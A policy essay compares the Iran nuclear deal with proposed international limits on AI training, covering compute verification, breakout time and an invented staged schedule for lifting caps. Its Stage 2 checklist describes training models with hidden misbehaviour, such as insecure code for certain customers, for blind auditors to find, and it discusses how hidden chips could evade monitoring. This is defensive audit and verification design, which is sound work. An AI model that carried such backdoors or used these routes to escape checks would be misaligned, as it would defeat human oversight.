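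The 10,000-chip boundary is uncertain because it rests largely on one researcher's satellite-image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Several small sites could also share one training run, and a government trying to hide training would choose its sites carefully. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines underwater sites as one way to hide, though it is unclear whether anyone could build them at the scale training needs.

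### Checking what the chips are doing

At Natanz, a device on the pipes continuously measured uranium enrichment. An AI data centre has no equivalent device, because the same chips can train a model, answer users' questions or run a weather forecast.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a substitute called compute accounting. Inspectors work out the most computing a site could have done, subtract the jobs they have verified, and see whether the remainder is large enough to hide a banned run:

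unverified compute = the site's maximum compute − compute used in verified jobs

A site with 10,000 H100 chips can perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. To rule out a secret run of 10^25, inspectors would have to verify about 71 percent of that work. For a secret run of 10^24 they would have to verify 97 percent, and at a larger site both shares would be higher.

Inspectors could verify jobs by re-running a random sample. If all *n* jobs in the sample pass, inspectors can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3/*n* of all jobs are false, regardless of the site's size. With 300 checks the bound is 1 percent, and with 10,000 it is 0.03 percent. But at a site with 100,000 chips, 1 percent of the work is the output of 1,000 chips. Re-running training is also difficult, because the chips in a training run work together as one machine and a check may tie up a large part of it.

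Inspectors also need a record that the operator cannot forge. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would tap the cable linking a data centre to the outside world and store evidence of what passes through it. The design covers only declared sites.

Most of the equipment needed to verify limits on AI training does not exist yet. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to check compliance: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think the three that rely on people could start with little preparation. They also think a determined state could probably get around the three technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

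AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments need not wait. Under its proposal for "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, question staff and read internal messages, code and computing logs, which the companies already keep for their own use. American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades, including in years of great tension.

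Warheads are easier to show to a rival than code. Mark Daley, an AI researcher at Western University in Canada, explains in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that the logs that prove a company has kept a limit may also reveal how it trains its models, how fast its country could expand computing in a crisis, and which sites do military work. Each side therefore restricts access, and opponents at home use the resulting doubts about compliance to demand more access. The AI Frontiers reply is that spies already take much of this information from AI companies. That may be true of commercial secrets, but it is unlikely to persuade a defence ministry that uses the same data centres.

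Daley's main example is the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. No scientist could have said which number was right, because each reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which inspectors would have had to check on site.

Other agreements have similar weaknesses. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system and that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under it until defectors exposed the work. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but none has ever done so, just as the IAEA apparently never used the Iran deal's 24-day procedure. Since 1978, US regulators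 have avoided the need for such demands by keeping resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, and an AI agreement could do the same.

Even perfect checks on chips would miss some progress, because researchers can find ways to get more from the same computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) cites a study which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the technical advances behind two leading models. No known method can find every group of eight chips in the world. Researchers still need big computers to test ideas that work only at large scale, but inspectors would not see much of the early work. Iran, by contrast, could not have enriched its 3.67 percent uranium to 20 percent without centrifuges, even with better methods.

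Scher lists 28 ways to monitor research itself, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews and AI-assisted review of company code. He estimates that tens of thousands of people can advance the leading models, few enough to watch. He also guesses that a legal ban would cut research on the most advanced AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. Such a ban would be far more intrusive than anything in the JCPOA, which restricted some nuclear research but did not require inspectors to read scientists' messages. Monitoring will also change if AI systems do most of the research, because copying software is easier than recruiting scientists.

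### Putting the steps in order

The sequence that led to Implementation Day worked because Iran's steps were physical and inspectors could confirm each one. Some steps to limit AI training are also of this kind. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting how much data can pass between small groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast connections to each other but only a slow link to the rest of the building, so they could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Iran similarly removed the pipework between its surplus centrifuges, and in both cases an inspector can look at the connections.

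Inspectors can visit sites, count chips and install cameras immediately. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of monitoring device in under two years and then fit it to existing chips, while most of the other methods they studied need years of research. An agreement could therefore begin with visits and replace the most intrusive visits as equipment improves.

Deciding who goes first would be harder with AI training than it was with uranium. Iran dismantled equipment while the other parties had sanctions relief ready in law, and the two sides gave up different things. Two countries that both limit their own training would have to move together in small matching steps, because whichever stopped training first would give its rival a head start.

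### An "AI breakout time"

The JCPOA's negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to make enough uranium for a bomb. In September 2026, shortly before a planned meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, one advocate of an AI pause applied the same idea to AI.

This proposal would set the limit so that a skilled and well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from the models the agreement allows to a gravely dangerous one, meaning a model that could improve itself without human help or help someone carry out an attack with biological weapons. Most proposals instead base the limit on how capable a model can be before it is dangerous.

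The target is longer than Iran's because estimates for AI are much less certain. Governments and international bodies react slowly, so the aim is for the true figure to be at least one year. If the estimate is too high by a factor of three, a pause designed for three years would still allow one, while a pause designed for one year would allow only four months. This is sensible, but the proposal gives no evidence that estimates won't be wrong by more than that.

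Governments could lengthen the breakout time mainly by lowering the cap on model capability or reducing the number of chips any one organisation may hold. Under the proposal, a pause allowing OpenAI's GPT-6 and a given number of chips might have the same breakout time as one allowing a weaker model, Anthropic's Fable 5.0, and twice as many chips. The limits would be adjustable, so if someone published a method that made training much more efficient, the body running the pause could order developers to delete their best permitted models and go back to weaker ones. The author's instinct is that developers should delete GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1 now.

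An important difference from uranium, acknowledged in the proposal, is that AI progress speeds itself up. Developers use each model to help build the next, so going from 80 to 100 percent of the way to a dangerous model takes less time than going from 60 to 80. Enriched uranium does not help a plant enrich more. Enrichment also goes fastest in the last stretch, since about nine-tenths of the work of reaching weapons grade is done by the time uranium is enriched to 20 percent, so the contrast is slightly overstated. However, physicists can calculate exactly how much work remains at each level of enrichment, and nobody knows how to do this for AI.

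Some of the proposal's own figures make the two-to-three-year target look hard to reach. Its author guesses that, at the current pace, developers are one to two years from AI that can fully improve itself. The best models that anyone can download are six to eight months behind the leaders. An agreement could order companies to delete their private models, but it could not recall downloaded ones. A team starting from a downloaded model would then be about 18 to 32 months from AI that can fully improve itself. Deleting every leading private model would therefore meet the target only on the more favourable guesses. On the others, chip limits would have to add the remaining time.

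The proposal does not explain how anyone would measure breakout time for AI. Experts could measure nearly everything they needed to estimate Iran's breakout time, and their estimates still ranged from seven to twelve months. For AI, they would need to know what a dangerous model looks like, how much work separates it from today's models, how good a cheater's secret methods are and how many chips the cheater has hidden. Of these, only the number of chips resembles anything the IAEA measures.

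The agreement would ban the most direct test, which would be to give a strong team the permitted models and chips and see how far it got in six months. Researchers could instead study how long companies have taken to match a rival's model, but matching an existing model is easier than building something new. Without an agreed method, each government could choose the estimate that suited its policy, just as each decided for itself whether the 2025 snapback was valid.

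### Why the time to react may shrink

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how long a country would have to respond if its rival secretly broke a pause. In his example, the leader is six months ahead, and a follower that cheats from the first day needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower gets about four-fifths of its initial progress by copying the leader, and has less to copy as it gets closer.

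While both sides comply, the gap between their models stays the same. But in the example their computing power doubles every six months, so the later the follower starts cheating, the faster it catches up. This takes 8.6 months if it starts cheating after one year of compliance and 5.7 months if it starts after two.

Gan then asks when both countries would still find the agreement worthwhile. In his example each country values the outcomes as follows: 3.2 for cheating without a response, 2.5 for both complying, and 1.0 for an open race. If a cheater is caught in time, the race resumes, so the cheater gets 1.0. Let *m* be the rate at which monitoring would reveal a breach, per month, and *w* the number of months before the cheater catches up. The chance that monitoring misses the breach is e^(−mw), so complying is at least as good as cheating if

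2.5 ≥ 1.0 + (3.2 − 1.0) × e^(−mw), which means mw ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 0.383

Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating, so *m* can be at most 0.056. The agreement therefore needs a response time of at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months, and from then on monitoring strong enough to deter cheating reduces each country's payoff by more than cooperation adds.

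Gan chose these values for illustration, so the 18.9-month figure is not a forecast. The results are sensitive to the values chosen. The agreement would last at least 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but would never start if it cost twice as much. Closer rivals have less time. If the follower were still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and cooperation would fail from the start at the original monitoring cost.

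Deterring a cheater takes much less monitoring than catching one. Monitoring at the minimum level would have only about a 32 percent chance of finding a secret breach in time. The Iran deal aimed for far more certainty than that.

Whether the response time shrinks depends partly on what an agreement limits. The Iran deal capped the number of centrifuges as well as the stock of uranium, so Iran's capacity could not grow quietly while it complied. In Gan's model, the time shrinks only because computing capacity keeps growing. If an agreement also froze the number of chips on each side, the response time would stay the same, but companies use the same chips to serve their customers and would resist.

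### What the others can take back

In the Iran deal, the United States could restore its sanctions and Iran could reinstall its stored centrifuges. Under an AI training agreement, how much the other parties can take back depends on what they conceded.

| What a party receives | What the others can do later |
|---|---|
| Permission to buy advanced chips | Stop further sales, but not recover chips already delivered |
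| Chips in a monitored data centre | Have inspectors cut the power |
| Chips that need a regularly renewed licence to run | Let the licence lapse |
| Permission to train a larger model | Forbid the next run, but not be sure that every copy of the model is gone |
| Permission to publish a training method | Nothing |

The licence is the closest equivalent to an American sanctions waiver, because relief ends unless someone renews it. But engineers would have to build the licence into chips so that a government could not remove it.

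The last two rows show the serious problem, because they describe what a developer gains when a training limit is lifted. A company can copy a trained model's weights onto a few storage drives, and inspectors cannot prove that no copy remains. Daley makes a similar point about cheating, that inspectors who discover a banned run after the developer has trained and copied the model have "information, not a warning". The parties can reduce the risk by keeping a new model's weights inside a guarded data centre during testing, but they cannot reverse a decision to let the weights leave.

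Iran's knowledge of advanced centrifuges was permanent too, but Iran still needed machines and uranium to use that knowledge, and other governments could see and count both. Anyone who has a trained model can run it with far less computing power than it took to train.

The threat to resume racing may not be believable. In Gan's model, each side holds back because the other promises to restart if it finds cheating. But if racing is very dangerous, the leader may prefer to keep waiting even after it finds cheating. When Gan assumes an 80 percent chance of catastrophe in a full race, the threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. Snapback had a milder version of this problem, because a government that used it expected Iran to stop observing its nuclear limits.

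### What would take the place of sanctions relief

Under the JCPOA, stronger states could offer Iran relief from their own sanctions. In an AI agreement, the strongest countries would be limiting themselves and each other. *First look* (Axios, 2026) describes a July 2026 proposal for the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would develop more powerful AI slowly. No outside power has sanctions on both countries that it could offer to lift.

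In a mutual pause, each country would mainly receive the other's restraint. In Gan's example, this gives each country 1.5 more than an open race would, with 0.9 from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from money saved. This has an advantage over the JCPOA's sanctions relief because a country that openly abandoned the pause would probably lose its rival's restraint within weeks, whereas the United States lost little at first by leaving the JCPOA in 2018.

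The leading countries might not value each other's restraint equally. Daley points out that a government has no reason to agree even to mutual monitoring if it thinks a lead in AI would last and be decisive. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history, finds a similar lesson in the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead, and the NPT became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other. China might see an AI pause that froze the United States ahead of it in much the same way as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

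Countries without leading AI companies would be more like Iran. They could accept inspections in exchange for chips or access to the best existing models. The international chemical weapons and nuclear agencies already help members use chemistry and nuclear technology peacefully, which Wasil and colleagues see as an incentive to join. The draft by Scher and colleagues would keep current AI applications available while halting dangerous advances. Everyone would then give up less during a pause, but those applications could not serve as a reward for complying with it.

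Agreements between equals can still fail over unrelated disputes. The New START arms treaty set the same warhead limits for Russia and the United States, but Russia stopped American inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine.

### The case that the comparison misleads

Some critics think the nuclear comparison is fundamentally wrong. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three main reasons.

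AI has far more uses than enriched uranium. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most politically important use of nuclear fission is the bomb. Companies already use AI in much of the economy, and many models are free to download. Limiting AI therefore means giving up more than limiting enrichment does. Iran had little practical need for enriched uranium in 2015, so it gave up mostly future ambitions, while an AI company under a cap would give up products that its customers want now.

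The critics also argue that AI has no input that governments can reliably keep from others. They point to smuggled chips and expect Chinese companies to match the leading chip makers eventually. Better methods also let developers do more with weaker chips, and anyone can copy a method or a trained model. On this view, export controls delay the technology's spread but cannot prevent it.

The critics also object that nuclear weapons have an all-or-nothing value. Even an old, crude bomb changes a country's position, so there is a clear line to defend. AI becomes more useful gradually, and the critics doubt that a sudden, decisive breakthrough is coming. They would rather build on standard-setting bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, and they worry that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes effort away from that.

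The objection about spread is strong against a permanent system for keeping AI from most countries, but weaker against a temporary cap on the largest training runs. Such a cap needs only a few years in which those runs require chips that governments can track, and the critics concede that export controls can provide such a window. The table of hidden sites suggests that the window exists for caps near 10^27 and may already have closed for caps near 10^24.

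The lack of a clear line for AI is the stronger objection to using the Iran deal as a model. The negotiators could count backwards from the amount of weapons-grade uranium in one bomb. AI has no agreed equivalent, so nobody can tell how much time a given limit gains.

RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that nuclear technology, like AI, did not come with a clear line between safe and dangerous uses. It attributes most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons to governments' arguments about where that line lay. The JCPOA's limits were also bargains, since nothing in physics makes uranium enriched to 3.67 percent safe and uranium enriched to 4 percent dangerous. Negotiators could likewise choose a compute cap that is roughly right and revise it. But before agreeing to a limit, the Iran deal's negotiators could calculate how much warning time it would give them,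 while AI negotiators would have to set a cap first and learn its warning time afterwards.

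## A staged lifting of AI training limits, worked through

Advocates of limits on AI training have written much more about imposing them than about ending them. But the main proposals do include some account of how the limits would end, and a schedule for lifting them can borrow from it.

### How existing proposals would end the limits

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, have written the most detailed proposal for limiting AI training. Their draft treaty aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires inspectors from both the United States and China to approve any smaller run above 10^22. It also bans further training of more than 10^23 FLOP on existing models. Several strong models of 2025 took somewhat more than 10^24 FLOP to train,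 including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model.

The first members of the treaty's Executive Council would be the United States and China, which would decide by consensus. A technical body under a Director-General could propose new thresholds, and either country could veto them. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Either country could therefore keep an emergency cut in the cap from lasting longer than that.

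Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions: a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), expert agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored development project. But they put these conditions in their discussion, not in the articles of the treaty, which has no end date. The Council would hold a review conference every three years, and only a consensus of its members could relax the cap, so either country could block the change even if all the conditions had been met.

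The *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, makes lifting limits depend on findings. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. More than 50,000 people had signed it when the Center for AI Safety wrote about it. The statement names nobody to judge whether these two conditions hold, so a government could find some scientists who agreed with it whether or not it wanted to resume development.

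Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, would lift limits mainly by date. He calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), but wants a law to slow it down. Under one of his proposals, a company that trained a much stronger model could not use it to improve later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could make the wait much longer (quoted in full in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland, 2026).

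Amodei also wants thresholds that would block a model whose abilities had outgrown its safety measures, according to the newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026). The block would end once the model's safety measures were found to be adequate.

| Proposal | Limit | What ends it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | No training above 10^24 FLOP | A vote | The United States and China, by consensus |
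| *Statement on Superintelligence* | No development of superintelligence | Two findings | Nobody named |
| Amodei's waiting period | No use of a much stronger model to improve later ones | A date | An agency could postpone it |
| Amodei's thresholds | No training or use of models that lack matching safety gains | A finding | Probably a government agency |

Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait of its own, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh reports that the company has also paused public releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. That pause depends on a condition rather than a date, but Anthropic itself will judge when the condition has been met.

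A short waiting period would not delay AI progress much. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay would be small because companies would carry on their research with the previous model, which would be only slightly weaker. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, but the explanation is convincing. Both delays are well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped slowing down might gain.

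### An invented schedule

The schedule below uses findings, dates and a vote at different points. Its numbers are all invented to make it specific enough to test, and none is a recommendation.

Suppose two leading countries, each with several AI companies, sign an agreement along with other countries that have none. On Start Day, all members stop training runs above 10^25 FLOP, counting a model's initial training and any later training together. An inspectorate counts chips and checks training runs. A panel of nine scientists judges the evidence on safety and needs seven votes to certify anything.

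| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Earliest start** | Month 6 | Month 24 | Month 48 |
| **Cap on one training run** | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| **Checklist** | Inspectors monitor 98 percent of each member's chips and have visited 30 sites of their choice | No run over the cap for 12 months; auditors find all 60 flaws that testers have hidden in models; hired attackers fail to steal any developer's model | Stage 2 conditions still hold; developers have correctly forecast the dangerous abilities of ten models in a row; the panel finds that developers can control models at the new cap |
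| **Who certifies** | Inspectorate | Inspectorate for the cap, panel for the rest | Panel, followed by votes in both leading countries' legislatures |
| **What members gain** | Larger runs; export licences for 100,000 chips for members without leading companies | Larger runs; sale of access to the new models | Larger runs; freedom to publish models |
| **Form** | One-year licence for each developer, which the inspectorate can revoke | Licence for each run; models stay in guarded data centres | Permanent change, though inspections continue |
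| **If the date comes and the conditions are unmet** | Cap stays at 10^25; inspectorate publishes what is missing and can certify on any later day | Cap stays at 3 × 10^25; Stage 1 licences continue; panel repeats the tests every six months | Cap stays at 10^26; legislatures cannot vote; members review the checklist every two years |

Each stage starts under the same rule:

start of stage = the later of its earliest date and the day the last approval arrives

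This is the reverse of the Iran deal's rule for Transition Day, so no stage can start on a date alone.

In Stage 2, testers hide a flaw by training a model to misbehave in a particular way, such as writing insecure code for certain customers, and then ask auditors who know nothing about the flaw to find it. The results are easy to count, which makes this a better checklist item than "scientific consensus". But auditors who find planted flaws might still miss one that arose by itself during training.

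The last stage is harder to reach because it lets developers publish models, which members cannot reverse. Until then, the inspectorate can revoke a licence or have a model taken offline. The legislatures' votes are a rough substitute for the public buy-in that the *Statement on Superintelligence* requires.

The caps also loosen as training methods improve, even if no one changes them. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. Between Start Day and month 48, the cap would rise 100-fold, from 10^25 to 10^27, and at that rate four years of better methods would multiply its effect by another 81. Developers could then train models that would have needed 8,100 times the original cap on Start Day.

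### A training run 0.7 percent over the cap

In month 20, a developer with a Stage 1 licence miscalculates and uses 3.02 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^25. The 0.7 percent excess does not matter for safety, since training methods that improve threefold a year improve by that much in about two days.

The schedule has no rule for small excesses. Stage 2 requires 12 months without a run over the cap, so every member would have to wait until month 32 for it to start, eight months late. The inspectorate would be under strong pressure to avoid calling the run a breach, much as the US government avoided calling Iran's extra heavy water one. If the inspectorate gave in, developers would learn that the cap was negotiable.

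A small automatic penalty would work better. For any excess of up to 1 percent, the developer could lose ten times that percentage from the cap on its next run, and the 12-month clock would keep running. The cap on this developer's next run would be about 7 percent lower. The penalty is a percentage because a fixed amount of compute would hardly matter once the cap had risen to 10^26.

The drawback is that some developers in a hurry would exceed the cap on purpose and accept the penalty. The panel could limit this by restarting the clock if a developer exceeded the cap again within two years. Even so, members would be accepting slightly soft caps in exchange for honest records.

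### An exemption requested in the last month

In month 5, inspectors are monitoring 3.88 million of one leading country's 4 million chips, or 97 percent. The country needs 98 percent for Stage 1. It asks the other members to exclude a military site with 60,000 unmonitored chips from the count, saying the site only runs logistics software. That would reduce the total to 3.94 million chips and raise the monitored share to 98.5 percent.

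The schedule gives nobody the power to grant this request, so the members would have to refuse it or quietly redefine the total. They would probably redefine the total, because refusing would delay Stage 1 and the gains they all want from it. The Joint Commission was in the same position when it settled Iran's exemptions two days before Implementation Day.

Three rules would make this less likely. Members would have to request exemptions at least 90 days before a stage's earliest date. A later request could count only towards the next stage. The inspectorate would publish each decision and the number of chips involved. But a real problem discovered in the last 90 days would delay everyone, and some governments would refuse to have a military site mentioned in public.

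*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a narrow emergency exception to a waiting period. An auditor could let a company use one named version of a model early for one specific incident, and a standards body or legislature would then confirm or revoke the decision. A staged lifting of training limits could include the same kind of exception, since an exception for one model and one purpose is hard to extend to other uses. The MIRI draft has much broader exceptions, which could let whole classes of activity, such as medical technology, exceed the cap.

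The request also reveals a mistake in the checklist. As Scher and colleagues point out, the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share. Even with 98 percent of its chips monitored, this country would have 80,000 unmonitored chips. At the chip speeds used in the earlier examples, those could complete a run at the Stage 1 cap in 11 days and reach about 10^27, the Stage 3 cap, in a year.

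Unmonitored chips could reach the Stage 1 cap within a year if the country had more than about 2,400 of them, or 0.06 percent of its total. Inspectors might never be able to confirm that the number is below this limit. Lower caps require more precise counts, yet the schedule sets its lowest caps at the start, when inspectors know least. The members could start with a higher cap that inspectors could enforce, but they would then have to allow larger models from the start.

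### Chips that never arrive

Stage 1 begins in month 6, and a member with no leading AI company receives export licences for 100,000 chips. A year later it has installed 15,000 of them. The manufacturer has sold most of its output to customers who ordered earlier, and banks will not finance data centres in a country that could lose its licences.

Inspectors would find the shortfall when they counted the chips, but the schedule requires the exporting country only to issue the licences, which it has done. The member would have no more of a case than Iran had when banks avoided doing business with it after sanctions were lifted.

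A better rule would promise the member delivery of the chips instead of permission to buy them. The leading countries would buy the 100,000 chips before Stage 1 and store them where the member could collect them. Letting the member suspend some of its own duties until the chips arrived would be a mistake, because its main duty is to admit inspectors and the other members depend on inspections for their safety.

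Buying 100,000 H100 chips to store would cost about $3.1 billion, since Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 at about $500,000 in 2025. Stored chips also lose value quickly as manufacturers release better ones. Guaranteeing a place in the manufacturer's queue and insuring the banks would cost less, but the leading countries would then be relying on private companies again.

The inspectorate should count chips as delivered when they reach the member's port. If it waited until the chips were running, a member could claim a shortfall by delaying its own building work or failing to provide the roughly 100 megawatts they need. The drawback is that a country with a weak electricity grid would gain little from chips that arrived on time.

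### Month 24 without the finding

By month 24, auditors have found only 57 of the 60 hidden flaws, so the panel does not certify Stage 2. The cap stays at 3 × 10^25 and existing licences continue. The schedule works as intended, but the refusal has less effect than it appears to.

Stage 2 would have raised the cap by a factor of about 3.3. If methods improve threefold a year, developers working under the old cap would make the same gain in about 13 months. The panel could leave the cap unchanged for years while models kept getting stronger.

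To prevent this, the inspectorate could lower the cap as methods improve. Every six months it would test the best models trained under the cap, and it would cut the cap if they had become much more capable. Under the MIRI draft's emergency rule, such a cut would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. The schedule could instead keep the cut in place unless both countries voted to cancel it. But a mistaken test could then hold back the whole industry, and the country that gained most from the mistake could refuse to correct it. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better methods, which is more intrusive.

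The test itself also needs better rules, because the panel repeats it every six months. Suppose the auditors' method misses 5 percent of flaws. Its chance of finding all 60 is

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

or about 5 percent. But if the auditors could try four times in two years, their chance of passing at least once would be about 17 percent, even if they had not improved. And a very good method that missed only 1 percent of flaws would still fail a single test 45 percent of the time.

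Using more flaws and allowing a few misses would help with both problems. If testers hid 181 flaws and let the auditors miss four, a method that missed 5 percent of flaws would still have only a 5 percent chance of passing each attempt, but one that missed 1 percent would pass about 96 percent of the time. Fewer good methods would need a second attempt, so the panel could limit repeats to one a year. Testers would have to prepare three times as many flaws, however. The larger test would also not show whether auditors could find flaws that nobody had planted.

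Companies that had bought chips and hired staff for a cap of 10^26 in month 24 would press the panel to change its mind. Calling month 24 the "earliest" date would help only a little. The panel could publish interim results every three months so that nobody first learned of a failure in month 24, though this would also give companies more time to lobby.

### A leading country leaves

In month 30, during Stage 2, one leading country elects a government that has promised to leave the agreement. If the members have copied the MIRI draft's withdrawal clause, the country must give 12 months' notice and, before it leaves, hand over its large groups of AI chips or make them permanently unusable.

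This would work only if the withdrawing government cooperated. If it expelled the inspectors and used 2 million of its chips for one training run, it could reach 10^27 FLOP, ten times the Stage 2 cap, in about two weeks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their clause goes further than anything they found in earlier treaties, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT.

They suggest three stronger measures. Each country could let the other install switches that can permanently shut down its chips, or new chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep running. Members could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them. With any of these, a country would lose much more by leaving than the United States did in 2018. But a government would have to give its main rival the power to turn off computers that its companies and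 public services use every day, and the rival might use that power in a trade dispute. It is hard to imagine either leading country accepting this early on, though requiring approval only for new chips, phased in over several years, seems less far-fetched.

The schedule still needs a rule for the country that stays when its rival withdraws. If that country kept to its cap for a year, as Iran did, it could lose its position entirely. If the cap ended at once, an announcement of withdrawal would restart the race. One compromise would be to keep the cap during 60 days of talks, then let the remaining country match whatever its rival was known to be training.

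Sixty days is a long time if the lead is small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, so 60 days would use up about a third of the American lead. The remaining country would also have to rely on intelligence about its rival's training, because the inspectors would be gone.

### Whether strict conditions would make the pause permanent

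The main objection to requiring findings is that they may never come. Alignment may be too hard to solve, experts may never agree that it has been solved, or a government may find it useful to keep them disagreeing. Iran had a similar reason to reject the broader conclusion as a condition for ending its nuclear limits. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Leicht thinks stopping AI progress and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder. He prefers to adjust the speed of development as security and public institutions allow.

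Supporters of limits disagree about whether this is a problem. A signatory of the *Statement on Superintelligence* wrote in Asia Times that the statement was a call for a global ban and "not a call for a temporary pause". One person who signed a letter on pacing AI development, quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

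Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so a treaty should allow for a long halt. A five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough. If the problem proves easier than they fear, leaders can agree to end the halt early. Lifland also doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, and wants to prevent dangerous models until they have that confidence.

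Lifting a limit too early is also harder to correct than lifting it too late. If a panel waits a year too long, it can certify the next stage the following year, but nobody can recall a published model. This is a good argument for strictness, although delay does some permanent harm too. Amodei emphasises the medical advances that AI could bring, and people who die waiting for them cannot be compensated later. Scher and colleagues accept that a secret project might eventually threaten the treaty, and that leaders would then have to weigh that risk against the risk of ending the treaty.

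The schedule reduces the problem by requiring less evidence for steps that can be reversed. If the panel never certified Stage 3, companies could still train models up to 10^26 FLOP and sell access to them. The members would have a permanent cap on the largest models but not a permanent pause. This improves on a treaty with a single ban and a single set of conditions for lifting it, though it would not satisfy a developer who believed the greatest benefits lay above the cap.

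Members could also replace a test that proved unworkable. At the two-year review, they could swap one item on the Stage 3 checklist for another if seven of the nine panel members and both leading countries agreed, but they could not just delete it. This would keep the schedule from stalling if, for example, nobody could forecast a model's abilities before training. It would also let impatient governments replace a hard test with an easy one, and requiring the panel's votes protects against that only if governments cannot dismiss its members.

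The reply is weakest on the quality of the findings. Given the current state of risk assessment, Lifland expects disputed judgement calls about whether to block models. Rival governments can check the numbers from the planted flaws and the attempted thefts, but the last Stage 3 condition, that developers can control a model larger than any they have trained, still depends on the opinion of nine people.
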